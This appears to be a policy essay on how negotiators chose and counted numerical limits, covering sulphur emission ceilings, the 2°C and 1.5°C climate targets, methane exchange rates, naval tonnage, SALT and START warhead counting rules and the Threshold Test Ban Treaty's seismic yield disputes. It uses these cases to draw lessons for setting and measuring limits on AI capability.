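Suppose that one area receives 10 units of sulphur and another receives 5, and that both can tolerate 4. The first exceeds its limit by 6 units and the second by 1. Closing 60% of each gap brings them down to 6.4 and 4.4, cuts of 36% and 12%. A flat 30% cut would bring them to 7 and 3.5, leaving the first area worse off than under the 60% rule and giving the second more protection than it needs.

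UNECE's second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, gives each country its own emission ceiling. Its negotiators had rejected an equal percentage cut in emissions as unscientific, then adopted an equal percentage cut in excess damage, set at 60%. Scientists supplied the critical loads, but the choice of 60% over 55% had no basis in any map or model. Some governments accepted ceilings looser than those the models produced, and the protocol only requires those governments to "make every effort" to tighten their ceilings later.

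Britain, which had refused the flat 30%, supported the new approach. By then it was also easier for Britain to burn less coal, because the government had defeated the miners' union and could open up the energy industry. The modellers estimated that the protocol saved several billion euros a year compared with a flat cut that protected nature equally well.

This approach made the negotiation much slower and harder to follow. The talks took about four years, and the protocol took another four to enter into force, compared with two for its predecessor. It has separate ceilings, special zones for very large countries and emission standards for new power stations. The modellers admitted in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book that only a few experts understood their main model in detail, and that losing trust in it was a serious risk. To maintain trust, they published their data, reviewed it with each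 country and trained officials to read the results.

Compliance remained simple to check, because a country only had to compare its annual emissions with one number in an annex. An AI agreement could likewise use a complicated method to derive simple limits. But the governments in the sulphur talks already agreed on how to measure emissions, while governments negotiating over AI would not have an agreed way to measure capability.

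### Two degrees

The UN climate convention of 1992 committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying what level was dangerous. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had suggested a possible limit in the 1970s. In a passage reproduced by Skeptical Science, he noted that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years.

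In 1995 an expert council that advises the German government made a similar argument. It put the global average temperature in the last warm period between ice ages at about 16.1°C and added half a degree as a tolerance, which gave a ceiling of 16.6°C. The average was then about 15.3°C, or about 0.7°C above the pre-industrial level, so the ceiling allowed 2°C of warming in total. The half degree did not come from the climate record. With a tolerance of one degree, the same argument would have given a limit of 2.5°C.

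Nordhaus had measured the 2 degrees from the temperature of the 1970s, but the council measured them from pre-industrial times, which made its limit stricter.

European Union environment ministers adopted a goal of limiting warming to 2°C in June 1996. According to the text quoted by DeSmog (2022), they also said that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should guide efforts to cut emissions. That is almost double the pre-industrial level of about 280. The best estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling was 2.5°C at the time and is 3°C today, so a concentration just under 550 would lead to more than 2°C of warming on either estimate. The goal later dropped the concentration figure but kept 2°C.

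The leaders of the G8 countries endorsed a 2°C limit on warming in July 2009. At the Copenhagen climate conference that December, negotiations on a binding treaty failed, and a group that included the United States and China wrote the number into a short political accord. Several countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord, and governments did not formally adopt the goal until they met in Cancún a year later. The accord let each government submit its own pledge instead of assigning it a share of the effort, which made the number easier to accept.

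People disagree about whether scientists or politicians chose the 2°C target. The Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?* credits the science, saying the EU drew on studies of climate damage in a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel. Pielke Jr., in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the target to the German council's statement and asks why it should not have been 1, 2.5 or 3 degrees. IDDRI, a French policy institute, found that scientists and politicians worked out the number together, and that neither compelling evidence nor an informed choice by negotiators explains it. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, says it grew out of rules of thumb that scientists and economists had used since the 1970s.

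The 2°C limit seems to have rested partly on evidence and partly on convenience. The evidence made 1°C look nearly impossible to achieve and 4°C look reckless, with harm rising steadily in between. Scientists could defend a range, but the only reason to choose 2°C over 1.8°C or 2.2°C was that a whole number was convenient.

### From 2°C to 1.5°C

Small island states, some of which could lose much of their land to rising seas, had campaigned for a 1.5°C limit since before Copenhagen. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments partly met this demand by agreeing to hold warming to "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

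The IPCC compared 1.5°C and 2°C closely only after the Paris conference asked it to. Its 2018 report found much less harm at 1.5°C. It projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70% to 90% at 1.5°C and by over 99% at 2°C. Science had a much larger part in the shift toward 1.5°C than in the original choice of 2°C, but politicians had picked both numbers that the scientists compared.

Governments increasingly treated 1.5°C as the real goal. "Well below 2°C" has no obvious stopping place, and 1.5°C was the only other temperature in the Paris text. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice agreed that 1.5°C was the goal, in a unanimous opinion that does not bind governments, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* explains. The court recognised that the Paris text puts 2°C first, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), but held that the scientific consensus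 and later decisions by governments had made 1.5°C the "primary temperature goal". It also noted that even 1.5°C is not safe for most countries, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

The legal standing of the 1.5°C goal improved just as the world was about to miss it. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above the pre-industrial average, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Scientists take the goal to mean an average over about two decades, so one hot year does not breach it. By that measure, warming was about 1.4°C in 2025 and rising by roughly 0.27°C per decade, so it would cross 1.5°C around 2029. The Paris text doesn't specify the averaging period or define "pre-industrial". Scientists usually use 1850 to 1900 as the baseline, but an earlier one could add up to 0.2°C, in which case warming may already have passed 1.5°C.

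No government will have broken a rule when average global warming passes 1.5°C, because the goal isn't divided into national shares. Players in the threshold experiments had equal money, so an equal payment was an obvious share. Countries differ in wealth, past emissions and the fuels they use, and no formula for dividing the effort is as obvious.

### The exchange rate for methane

A country that promises to cut greenhouse gases needs a way to add different gases together. Governments convert each gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide by multiplying its weight by its *global warming potential*. This is the heating a tonne of the gas causes over 100 years, divided by the heating from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC estimates these values and revises them as the science improves.

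Governments have fixed methane's warming value relative to carbon dioxide by treaty three times. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a new value could apply only to targets agreed after the change, so a revised scientific estimate could not make an existing target harder to meet. *Common metrics*, from the UN climate convention's secretariat, lists the decisions.

An invented farming country emitted 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.4 million tonnes of methane in its base year. It now emits 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the same 1.4 million tonnes of methane, roughly what New Zealand emits. The totals are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

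| Methane value | IPCC report | When governments adopted it | Base-year total | Total now | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1995 | 1997, for Kyoto's first period (2008–2012) | 79.4 | 64.4 | 18.9% |
| 25 | 2007 | 2011, for Kyoto's second period (2013–2020) | 85.0 | 70.0 | 17.6% |
| 28 | 2013 | 2018, for reports under the Paris Agreement | 89.2 | 74.2 | 16.8% |

If the country had promised to stay below 68 million tonnes, it would keep its promise using a methane value of 21 and break it using 25 or 28. The same would happen with a promise to cut emissions by 18%, even though the base year is recalculated too. A country that had cut its methane instead would look better after each revision. Real totals usually change less than these, because the value for nitrous oxide, another farm gas, fell from 310 to 298 to 265 over the same reports.

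Treaty values for methane's global warming potential lag the science by years. Governments never used the IPCC's 2001 figure of 23 for Kyoto targets. They required every country to use 28 by the end of 2024, three years after the IPCC replaced that figure with 27 for methane from farms and waste and 29.8 for methane from fossil fuels. They will consider another update by 2028. The delay matters less than it seems, because the IPCC's uncertainty range of about 11 either way includes 21, 25 and 28.

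The choice of a 100-year period affects the total far more than any of the revisions. Most methane breaks down within a few decades, so its value over 20 years is higher, at 84 in the 2013 report. Using that value would raise the invented country's total from 74.2 to 152.6 million tonnes. One hundred years is a round number with no special physical significance. Lynch, Cain and colleagues argue that any single exchange rate can mislead, because steady methane emissions add little further warming while steady carbon dioxide emissions keep adding more. They propose a method that depends mainly on whether methane emissions are rising or falling. Governments may report such alternatives as extra information, but the official totals still use the 100-year period.

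An AI agreement could similarly fix its test tasks and marking rules for a set period, so that a new edition of the test did not put a developer in breach overnight. The comparison does not hold for improvements in elicitation. A tonne of methane warms the world by the same amount whatever value the IPCC publishes, but when people find a better way to use an AI model, the model can do more for anyone who knows the method. An agreement that ignored these improvements until the next period would miss a real increase in danger.

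### Reaching a number and keeping it

Negotiators chose 30%, 60% and 2°C when the evidence supported a range rather than an exact figure. All three also left governments some flexibility. The Soviet Union was already on course to exceed the 30% cut, some countries signed ceilings looser than the 60% rule implied, and the 2°C goal set no limit for any individual country. A prominent number is easier for governments to find, but its prominence probably can't make them accept a costly limit.

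States can agree on a number that isn't round if they all accept its source. Governments have used 21, 25 and 28 for methane's 100-year warming effect relative to carbon dioxide because the IPCC is the only body whose estimates they all recognise. Schelling found the same effect in a game where two players had to divide $16. When a mediator suggested $11 and $5, all 15 players wrote down those amounts. AI has no equivalent of the IPCC whose test scores Washington and Beijing would both accept, so for now a round number is easier to agree on.

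The numbers lasted until an equally obvious alternative became available. Negotiators replaced the 30% cut once critical loads gave them another simple rule, and governments shifted from 2°C towards 1.5°C, which was already in the treaty. Governments change methane's value only at dates they choose, which has kept the system in use for almost thirty years even though that value has risen by a third.

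A round number can also stay the same when what it measures changes, as the 2°C limit did when its baseline moved from the 1970s to pre-industrial times. AI limits would be especially prone to this, since a model's time horizon depends on the success rate and the tasks that testers use. If testers replaced the tasks, negotiators who kept a limit of 24 hours could change the level of capability it allowed without noticing. To keep that level the same, they would have to restate the limit as something like 17 or 31 hours, and then defend a number that nobody would have picked.

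## Counting rules in arms control

Governments that agree on a numerical limit must also agree on what it counts. This is difficult with weapons because no government wants a rival to take its missiles apart. American and Soviet negotiators couldn't see how many warheads the other side's missiles carried, so they agreed on a number for each missile type. This kind of convention, which assigns an object a number regardless of the true figure, is called a *counting rule*. A limit on training compute relies on a similar convention, with compute as the usual proxy for AI capability.

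### Tons without fuel

When five naval powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to cap the tonnage of their battleships, they also had to agree on how to measure it. A ship's displacement, or weight, can vary by thousands of tons with the fuel, water and ammunition aboard, and navies had been reporting it with different assumptions about the load. The negotiators therefore defined *standard displacement* as the weight of a ship fully crewed and loaded for war, but without fuel or spare water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to carry enough to cross oceans and would otherwise have had to give up guns or armour to stay under the limit. By this measure, no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships in total, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

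Some governments stretched the rules and others lied. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, each capped at 33,000 tons. It built them at about 36,000 tons, relying on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. The Washington treaty did not count carriers under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed one of about 8,000 tons. The 1930 London treaty closed that gap before Japan had finished the ship.

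The 1930 treaty also sorted cruisers by the size of their guns. Japan built four "light" cruisers with 6.1-inch guns and declared them at 8,500 tons, though they weighed far more. It designed them so that it could later fit 8-inch guns, which it did from 1939. Germany and Italy each declared new battleships at 35,000 tons that displaced more than 40,000. The treaties' definition of standard displacement had settled how to calculate a ship's weight, but no country had the right under the treaties to measure another country's ships.

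Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker agreement in 1936, which dropped the limits on total tonnage and kept only caps on individual ships. They raised the limit on battleship guns from 14 to 16 inches in 1937 and the limit on battleship size to 45,000 tons in 1938. By then Japan was building battleships of more than 60,000 tons. Governments tightened and relaxed these limits because of bargains made and broken, not because of any discovery about ships.

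### Silos and launch tubes

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles. Neither country would admit inspectors, so each had to rely on satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call "national technical means". A satellite can photograph a missile silo, which takes months to dig, but not the warheads inside. The two governments therefore counted *launchers*, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines.

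The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new silos after 1 July 1972. It capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. It doesn't give the number of silos each country had, which the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists as 1,054 and 1,618. Any tubes beyond the existing 656 and 740 had to replace older launchers, so the combined totals of silos and tubes stayed at 1,710 and 2,358.

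The Soviet Union thus kept 38% more launchers. The United States could accept the gap because it had more bombers and led in fitting one missile with several separately targeted warheads, and the agreement counted neither advantage. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States tested such missiles during a one-year delay in starting the talks, about five years before the Soviet Union did, and the negotiators then placed no restriction on them. The United States later put three-warhead Minuteman III missiles in 550 silos. If each replaced a single-warhead missile, that added 1,100 warheads without changing the launcher count.

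The agreement barred each side from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the delegations never agreed on what made a missile heavy. The Americans recorded their own definition, and the Soviet Union, which had not accepted it, soon deployed a much larger "light" missile, the SS-19.

### One test counts for a whole type

By the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles with several warheads, and the US Congress had asked that any new treaty give the two sides equal numbers. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for multiple-warhead missiles.

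From the air, a silo with a ten-warhead missile may look much like one with a single-warhead missile. The negotiators therefore based the count on flight tests, which each side could track from a distance. Once a country had tested a type of missile with separately aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it held. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* applies a similar rule to two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where every silo counted as a multiple-warhead launcher although some held single-warhead missiles.

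SALT II had no limit on total warheads. It capped the number on each existing type of land-based missile at the largest number its owner had tested, and listed the tested figures for submarine missiles too. They ran from four for one Soviet missile to fourteen for an American submarine missile. The figures could be wrong in either direction:

- The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads but had never deployed it with more than three. It promised not to exceed three while the treaty lasted.
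- The American Trident C-4 was down for seven, although the Navy designed it for eight and planned to deploy it with eight. As a footnote in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979) explains, the figure covered only warheads actually released by May 1979, and left out simulated releases.

The listed figure was four too high for one American missile and one too low for another. The Soviet Union could accept both errors because it had watched the tests.

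Aircraft needed visible signs of whether they could do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker planes built on a bomber design, and it agreed to alter them so that an observer could see they couldn't. The negotiators also had to define a "new type" of missile, and chose one that differed from existing types by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry. The US Senate never voted on the treaty, but both governments said they would respect it. The United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits in late 1986.

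### Attributed warheads

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which made a limit on warheads practical. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, with at most 4,900 of the warheads on missiles.

Instead of counting warheads directly, each country multiplied the number of the other's missiles of each type by the number of warheads attributed to that type in a shared database, then added up the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the attributed number was usually the largest number tested on that missile. Inspectors could examine a missile to confirm that it carried no more than its attributed number. They didn't have to establish the exact number, which would have been harder and revealed more.

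If a missile's count had depended only on its tests, a government could have tested a large missile with one warhead and added more later. The *START Treaty*, published by the U.S. State Department, therefore set a minimum count for most new types, equal to 40% of the weight the missile could throw divided by the weight of the lightest warhead vehicle its owner had tested on it, rounded down. If a missile could throw 3,000 kilograms and its lightest warhead vehicle weighed 250, the result was 4.8, so the missile counted as at least four warheads even if it had only ever flown with one. Simulated warhead releases in tests now counted too. Because the counts depended on tests, each side also had to broadcast its test data without encryption and hand over the recordings, except for a few exempt flights a year.

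### One bomber, three numbers

START I treated bombers far more generously than missiles. An American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, though the treaty allowed it to carry 20. A Soviet one counted as 8, though it was allowed 16. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, although some could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. New START, signed in 2010, counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead.

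| Bomber and its load | Real weapons | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 20 long-range cruise missiles | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Soviet or Russian, 16 long-range cruise missiles | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Either country's, 16 bombs | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the United States has 60 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each, for a total of 1,200 weapons. Under START I, the bombers would count as 600 of the 6,000 warheads allowed, or 10%. Under New START, they would count as 60 of 1,550, or about 4%.

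Discounting bombers made sense because they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. They take hours to reach their targets, their crews can turn back, and they must get past air defences, which the treaties did not limit. A rule that favoured bombers over missiles therefore pushed both countries towards the weapons that each feared less.

The negotiators settled the size of the discount by bargaining. The 10-warhead figure applied to the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles, and the 8-warhead figure to the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted at the full load it was equipped to carry. If the discounted bombers were fully loaded, the rule would have left up to 1,500 American weapons and 1,440 Soviet ones uncounted. These totals are so close that the negotiators were probably aiming for balance.

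### The treaty that left counting to each side

START II, signed in 1993, would have limited each side to 3,500 warheads, but it never entered into force. The next treaty that did, the Moscow Treaty, had no counting rules. President George W. Bush had wanted to cut the American force without a formal agreement, while President Vladimir Putin had wanted a binding one. The treaty they signed in May 2002 required each country to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that it was fewer than 500 words long, while START I was several hundred pages.

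Russia had asked for START-style rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, some reports said it wanted to count each missile at the most warheads it could carry, with no credit for removing some. The United States refused because its planned force would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads. That total included the capacity of submarines under repair and of four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional weapons, which together had room for nearly 800 nuclear warheads. The United States wanted to count only "operationally deployed" warheads, and Russia conceded.

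Each government then counted in its own way, so the two totals measured different things. The United States included bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, except for some spares. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were loaded on aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* adds that Russia never said publicly which warheads it thought the treaty limited.

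This did less harm than it might have. START I stayed in force until December 2009, so both countries kept exchanging data and admitting inspectors under its rules. They replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, almost two years before its only deadline, so they never had to compare final totals.

### Warheads on missiles

START I and its inspections were about to end, which gave both governments a reason to negotiate again. In July 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed on a range of 1,500 to 1,675 warheads, and their negotiators settled on 1,550. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, the treaty also allows each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

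For missiles, New START counted the warheads aboard each one instead of using an attributed number. A missile built for eight warheads but carrying four counted as four. Each country declared its total every six months. Ten times a year, the other could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and choose one missile at random to check. If a country had put more warheads than it listed on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. Test data mattered less under this rule, and the two sides exchanged them for only five flights a year.

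Bombers did not fit this approach, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them day to day. Inspectors would have found none, so the parties chose what the Congressional Research Service calls an "arbitrary number".

Critics attacked that choice at once. The White House had announced that the new limit was 74% below START I's and 30% below the Moscow Treaty's upper figure. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) accepted the arithmetic but called the bomber rule "fake" because it freed a large pool of warhead spaces. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The critics were right to object to the comparison with earlier limits, since the rule change cuts the 60 bombers in the example above from 600 counted warheads to 60 without anyone removing a weapon. Their criticism of the treaty itself is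 weaker, because both governments knew what a bomber could carry and the limit of 700 still covered the aircraft themselves.

### What counting rules buy and what they cost

A good counting rule removes disputes over facts that neither side can check. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow accused each other of many violations involving radars, encrypted test data and the size of missiles. But they did not need to argue about how many warheads were in a given silo, because a database listed the number to count. The rule also lets each side avoid revealing how it loads its forces. Both benefits depend on the count being somewhat inaccurate, since a fully accurate one would require full access.

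A drawback of counting rules is that governments shape their forces around them. After SALT I, they put more warheads in each silo. Japanese cruisers built with replaceable guns are an older example. The United States altered some B-52 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, which took them off the New START count. Russia had relatively few missiles but put many warheads on each. In September 2022, the last time it declared its total, it reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. It also developed weapons outside the treaty's categories, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo.

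A count can also be too high. START I counted an empty silo as holding a loaded missile until its owner blew it up or dug it out. The United States finished removing its ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos in 2005, but for several years afterward the count still included their 500 warheads.

The hardest choice is whether to count what a weapon carries today or what it could carry. START I mostly counted each missile as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with, which overstated some forces but left little room for a sudden increase. New START counted the warheads actually on missiles, which was more accurate, but a government could remove warheads, store them, and put them back within months or a few years. An AI limit raises the same choice between a model's measured score and the higher score that better elicitation might bring. A rule in the style of START I would assign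 every version of a model the best result anyone had obtained from any version, plus an allowance for future methods. Developers would rightly complain that this overstates what most versions can do, but it would prevent separate arguments about each version.

Leaving aside START II, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed five agreements on long-range nuclear arms between 1972 and 2010 and counted differently in each. New technology forced the change in counting from SALT I to SALT II, and inspections made START I's warhead limit workable. Bargaining settled most of the rest, including the discount for bombers and the removal of counting rules in 2002. Radiation limits fell when estimates of the harm rose, but neither START I's limit of 6,000 warheads nor New START's limit of 1,550 came from an estimate of how many warheads would make a war catastrophic. Each was a cut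 that both governments could accept given their existing arsenals. The counting rules lasted about a decade on average, partly because a missile type stays in service for decades. Progress in computing, by contrast, repeatedly made the speed limits on exported computers obsolete.

### After New START

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, refusing inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no other agreement limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

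Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August without a successor agreement.

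In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, claimed that the United States had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to a Russian state media report (Мамров, 2026, *Гатилов*). This is one side's account, but it describes the reserve that New START's rules left in place. In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

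Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contains no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more, and that he would find that hard.

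A treaty among the United States, Russia and China would need a new counting rule as well as a new limit. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. New START's rule would count few of those warheads, while START I's would attribute warheads to nearly every missile China had deployed.

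## Deciding whether a limit has been crossed

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the closest arms-control parallel to judging an AI system by its test scores. It capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A counting rule lets governments ignore what a particular missile carries, but this limit applied to the actual yield of each test. For most of the next sixteen years, each government could only estimate the other's yields from vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. Both said they were keeping to the limit, but Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of breaking it.

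### Where 150 kilotons came from

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They wanted an agreement to show for their summit, and a deal on missiles was not ready. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how the proposed limit changed during the trip. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because he had learned overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

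Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three levels. The 150-kiloton limit had the advantage of hardly affecting American weapons plans. It also removed a Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, but the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic island where it was thought to have tested up to about 3,000 kilotons. The limit applied only from 31 March 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test bigger warheads first.

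### From a distant tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends compression waves, called *P waves*, through the body of the Earth. Seismologists at a distant station measure the largest swing on the recording in the first few seconds and calculate a magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the size of the ground's movement in nanometres, *T* is the length of one cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for the distance the wave has travelled. Seismologists then average the results from many stations.

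Analysts convert the magnitude into a yield using a line fitted to explosions whose yields they already know. The Americans fitted their line to their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. Because both scales are logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. On the Nevada line, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

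The Nevada line did not fit Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union held most of its tests. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath it is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave strongly. Identical bombs therefore produce a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and an analyst who applies the Nevada line to a Soviet test will greatly overestimate its yield. Seismologists call this difference in magnitude the *bias* between the sites.

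American officials had good reason to expect this. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in a test called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### One magnitude, two yields

The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had magnitudes of about 6.2. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions, with *Y* as the yield in kilotons:

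log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, so *Y* ≈ 630 kilotons

The seismologist Lynn Sykes later worked out a formula for Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site where the disputed tests took place. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives magnitude = 4.483 + 0.787 log₁₀ *Y*. Solving for a magnitude of 6.2:

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.2 − 4.483) / 0.787 = 2.18, so *Y* ≈ 152 kilotons

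The same seismic magnitude can indicate a test at the limit or at four times the limit, depending on the rock. Americans argued mostly about how much to subtract from the magnitude of a Soviet test before using the Nevada formula.

| Amount subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official correction from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
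| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Writing the limit as a seismic magnitude would have avoided the formula, but a cap of 6.2 would have allowed the United States about 630 kilotons in Nevada and the Soviet Union about 152 in Kazakhstan. A limit stated in the units the instrument measures is easier to apply, but it is unfair if the instrument responds differently to the two sides.

### The charges

When the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the United States corrected its estimates for bias, which cut them by nearly half. The seismic magnitudes of Soviet tests then rose from about 5.8 in the first years of the limit to 6.2, and the corrected estimates were soon above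 150 kilotons again.

President Ronald Reagan said in 1983 that there was "every reason to believe" the Soviet Union had broken the treaty many times. From January 1984 his administration's reports to Congress described some Soviet tests as "likely" violations. The Senate still had not approved the treaty, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

By 1988 officials were treating uncertainty about Soviet compliance as evidence of a violation. The head of the arms control agency told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Being unable to confirm compliance is a good reason to seek better measurements, but it does not make a violation likely.

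### The case that the correction was political

*A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, is the fullest statement of the critics' case. It describes how, after the first high readings in 1976, the government withheld yield estimates from the public and then looked for scientific grounds to doubt them. The Carter White House ordered the intelligence agencies to change their method in 1977, and tests previously estimated at 300 kilotons then counted as legal. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said officials had adjusted their criteria "to keep Soviet tests within the 150-kiloton limit", and that some tests appeared to reach 400 kilotons by the criteria in use when the treaty was signed.

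The critics' best argument compared Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the size of the bias. Waves from two tests at the same site cross the same rock, so analysts can compare the yields even if they can't determine either one exactly. The critics estimated that Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests were near the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. For the later tests to be legal, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which the critics found incredible for a government that usually did as much as its agreements allowed.

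The critics also argued that the Soviet Union had a motive to cheat, because it was deploying new missiles with warheads in the megaton range (1,000 kilotons or more) and was unlikely to have done so without large tests. They said it had already broken the 1963 treaty on atmospheric testing by letting radioactive debris drift across its borders. The 1974 treaty did not ban deliberate concealment, so a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a cavity. The critics also distrusted the treaty's planned exchange of test data, because a cheating government could supply false yields that made all its other tests look smaller.

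### The seismologists' reply

Several independent methods confirmed the bias. Besides P waves, an explosion makes *Rayleigh waves*, which travel along the surface and so largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. With the Nevada formula, P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. Subtracting about 0.45 from the Kazakh magnitudes made the two sets of estimates agree, and a separate method based on P-wave arrival times gave the same figure.

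The 1977 correction was therefore too small. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a correction was needed, but recommended about half of what the data suggested to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh complain that officials imposed 0.2 when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. So both sides thought politics had influenced the number, but they disagreed about the direction. The low figure also led to the next round of charges, because a test at the limit with a magnitude of 6.2 was estimated at 355 kilotons.

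The critics were right that Soviet yields had gone up, since a rise in magnitude from 5.8 to 6.2 roughly triples the yield on either formula. But the possibility they dismissed now looks true. On the Shagan River formula, a magnitude of 5.8 is about 47 kilotons, and Sykes found no test above 120 kilotons there between July 1973 and June 1979. The Soviet Union had held its largest tests on the Arctic island before the limit took effect, and may later have moved its bigger permitted tests to Kazakhstan.

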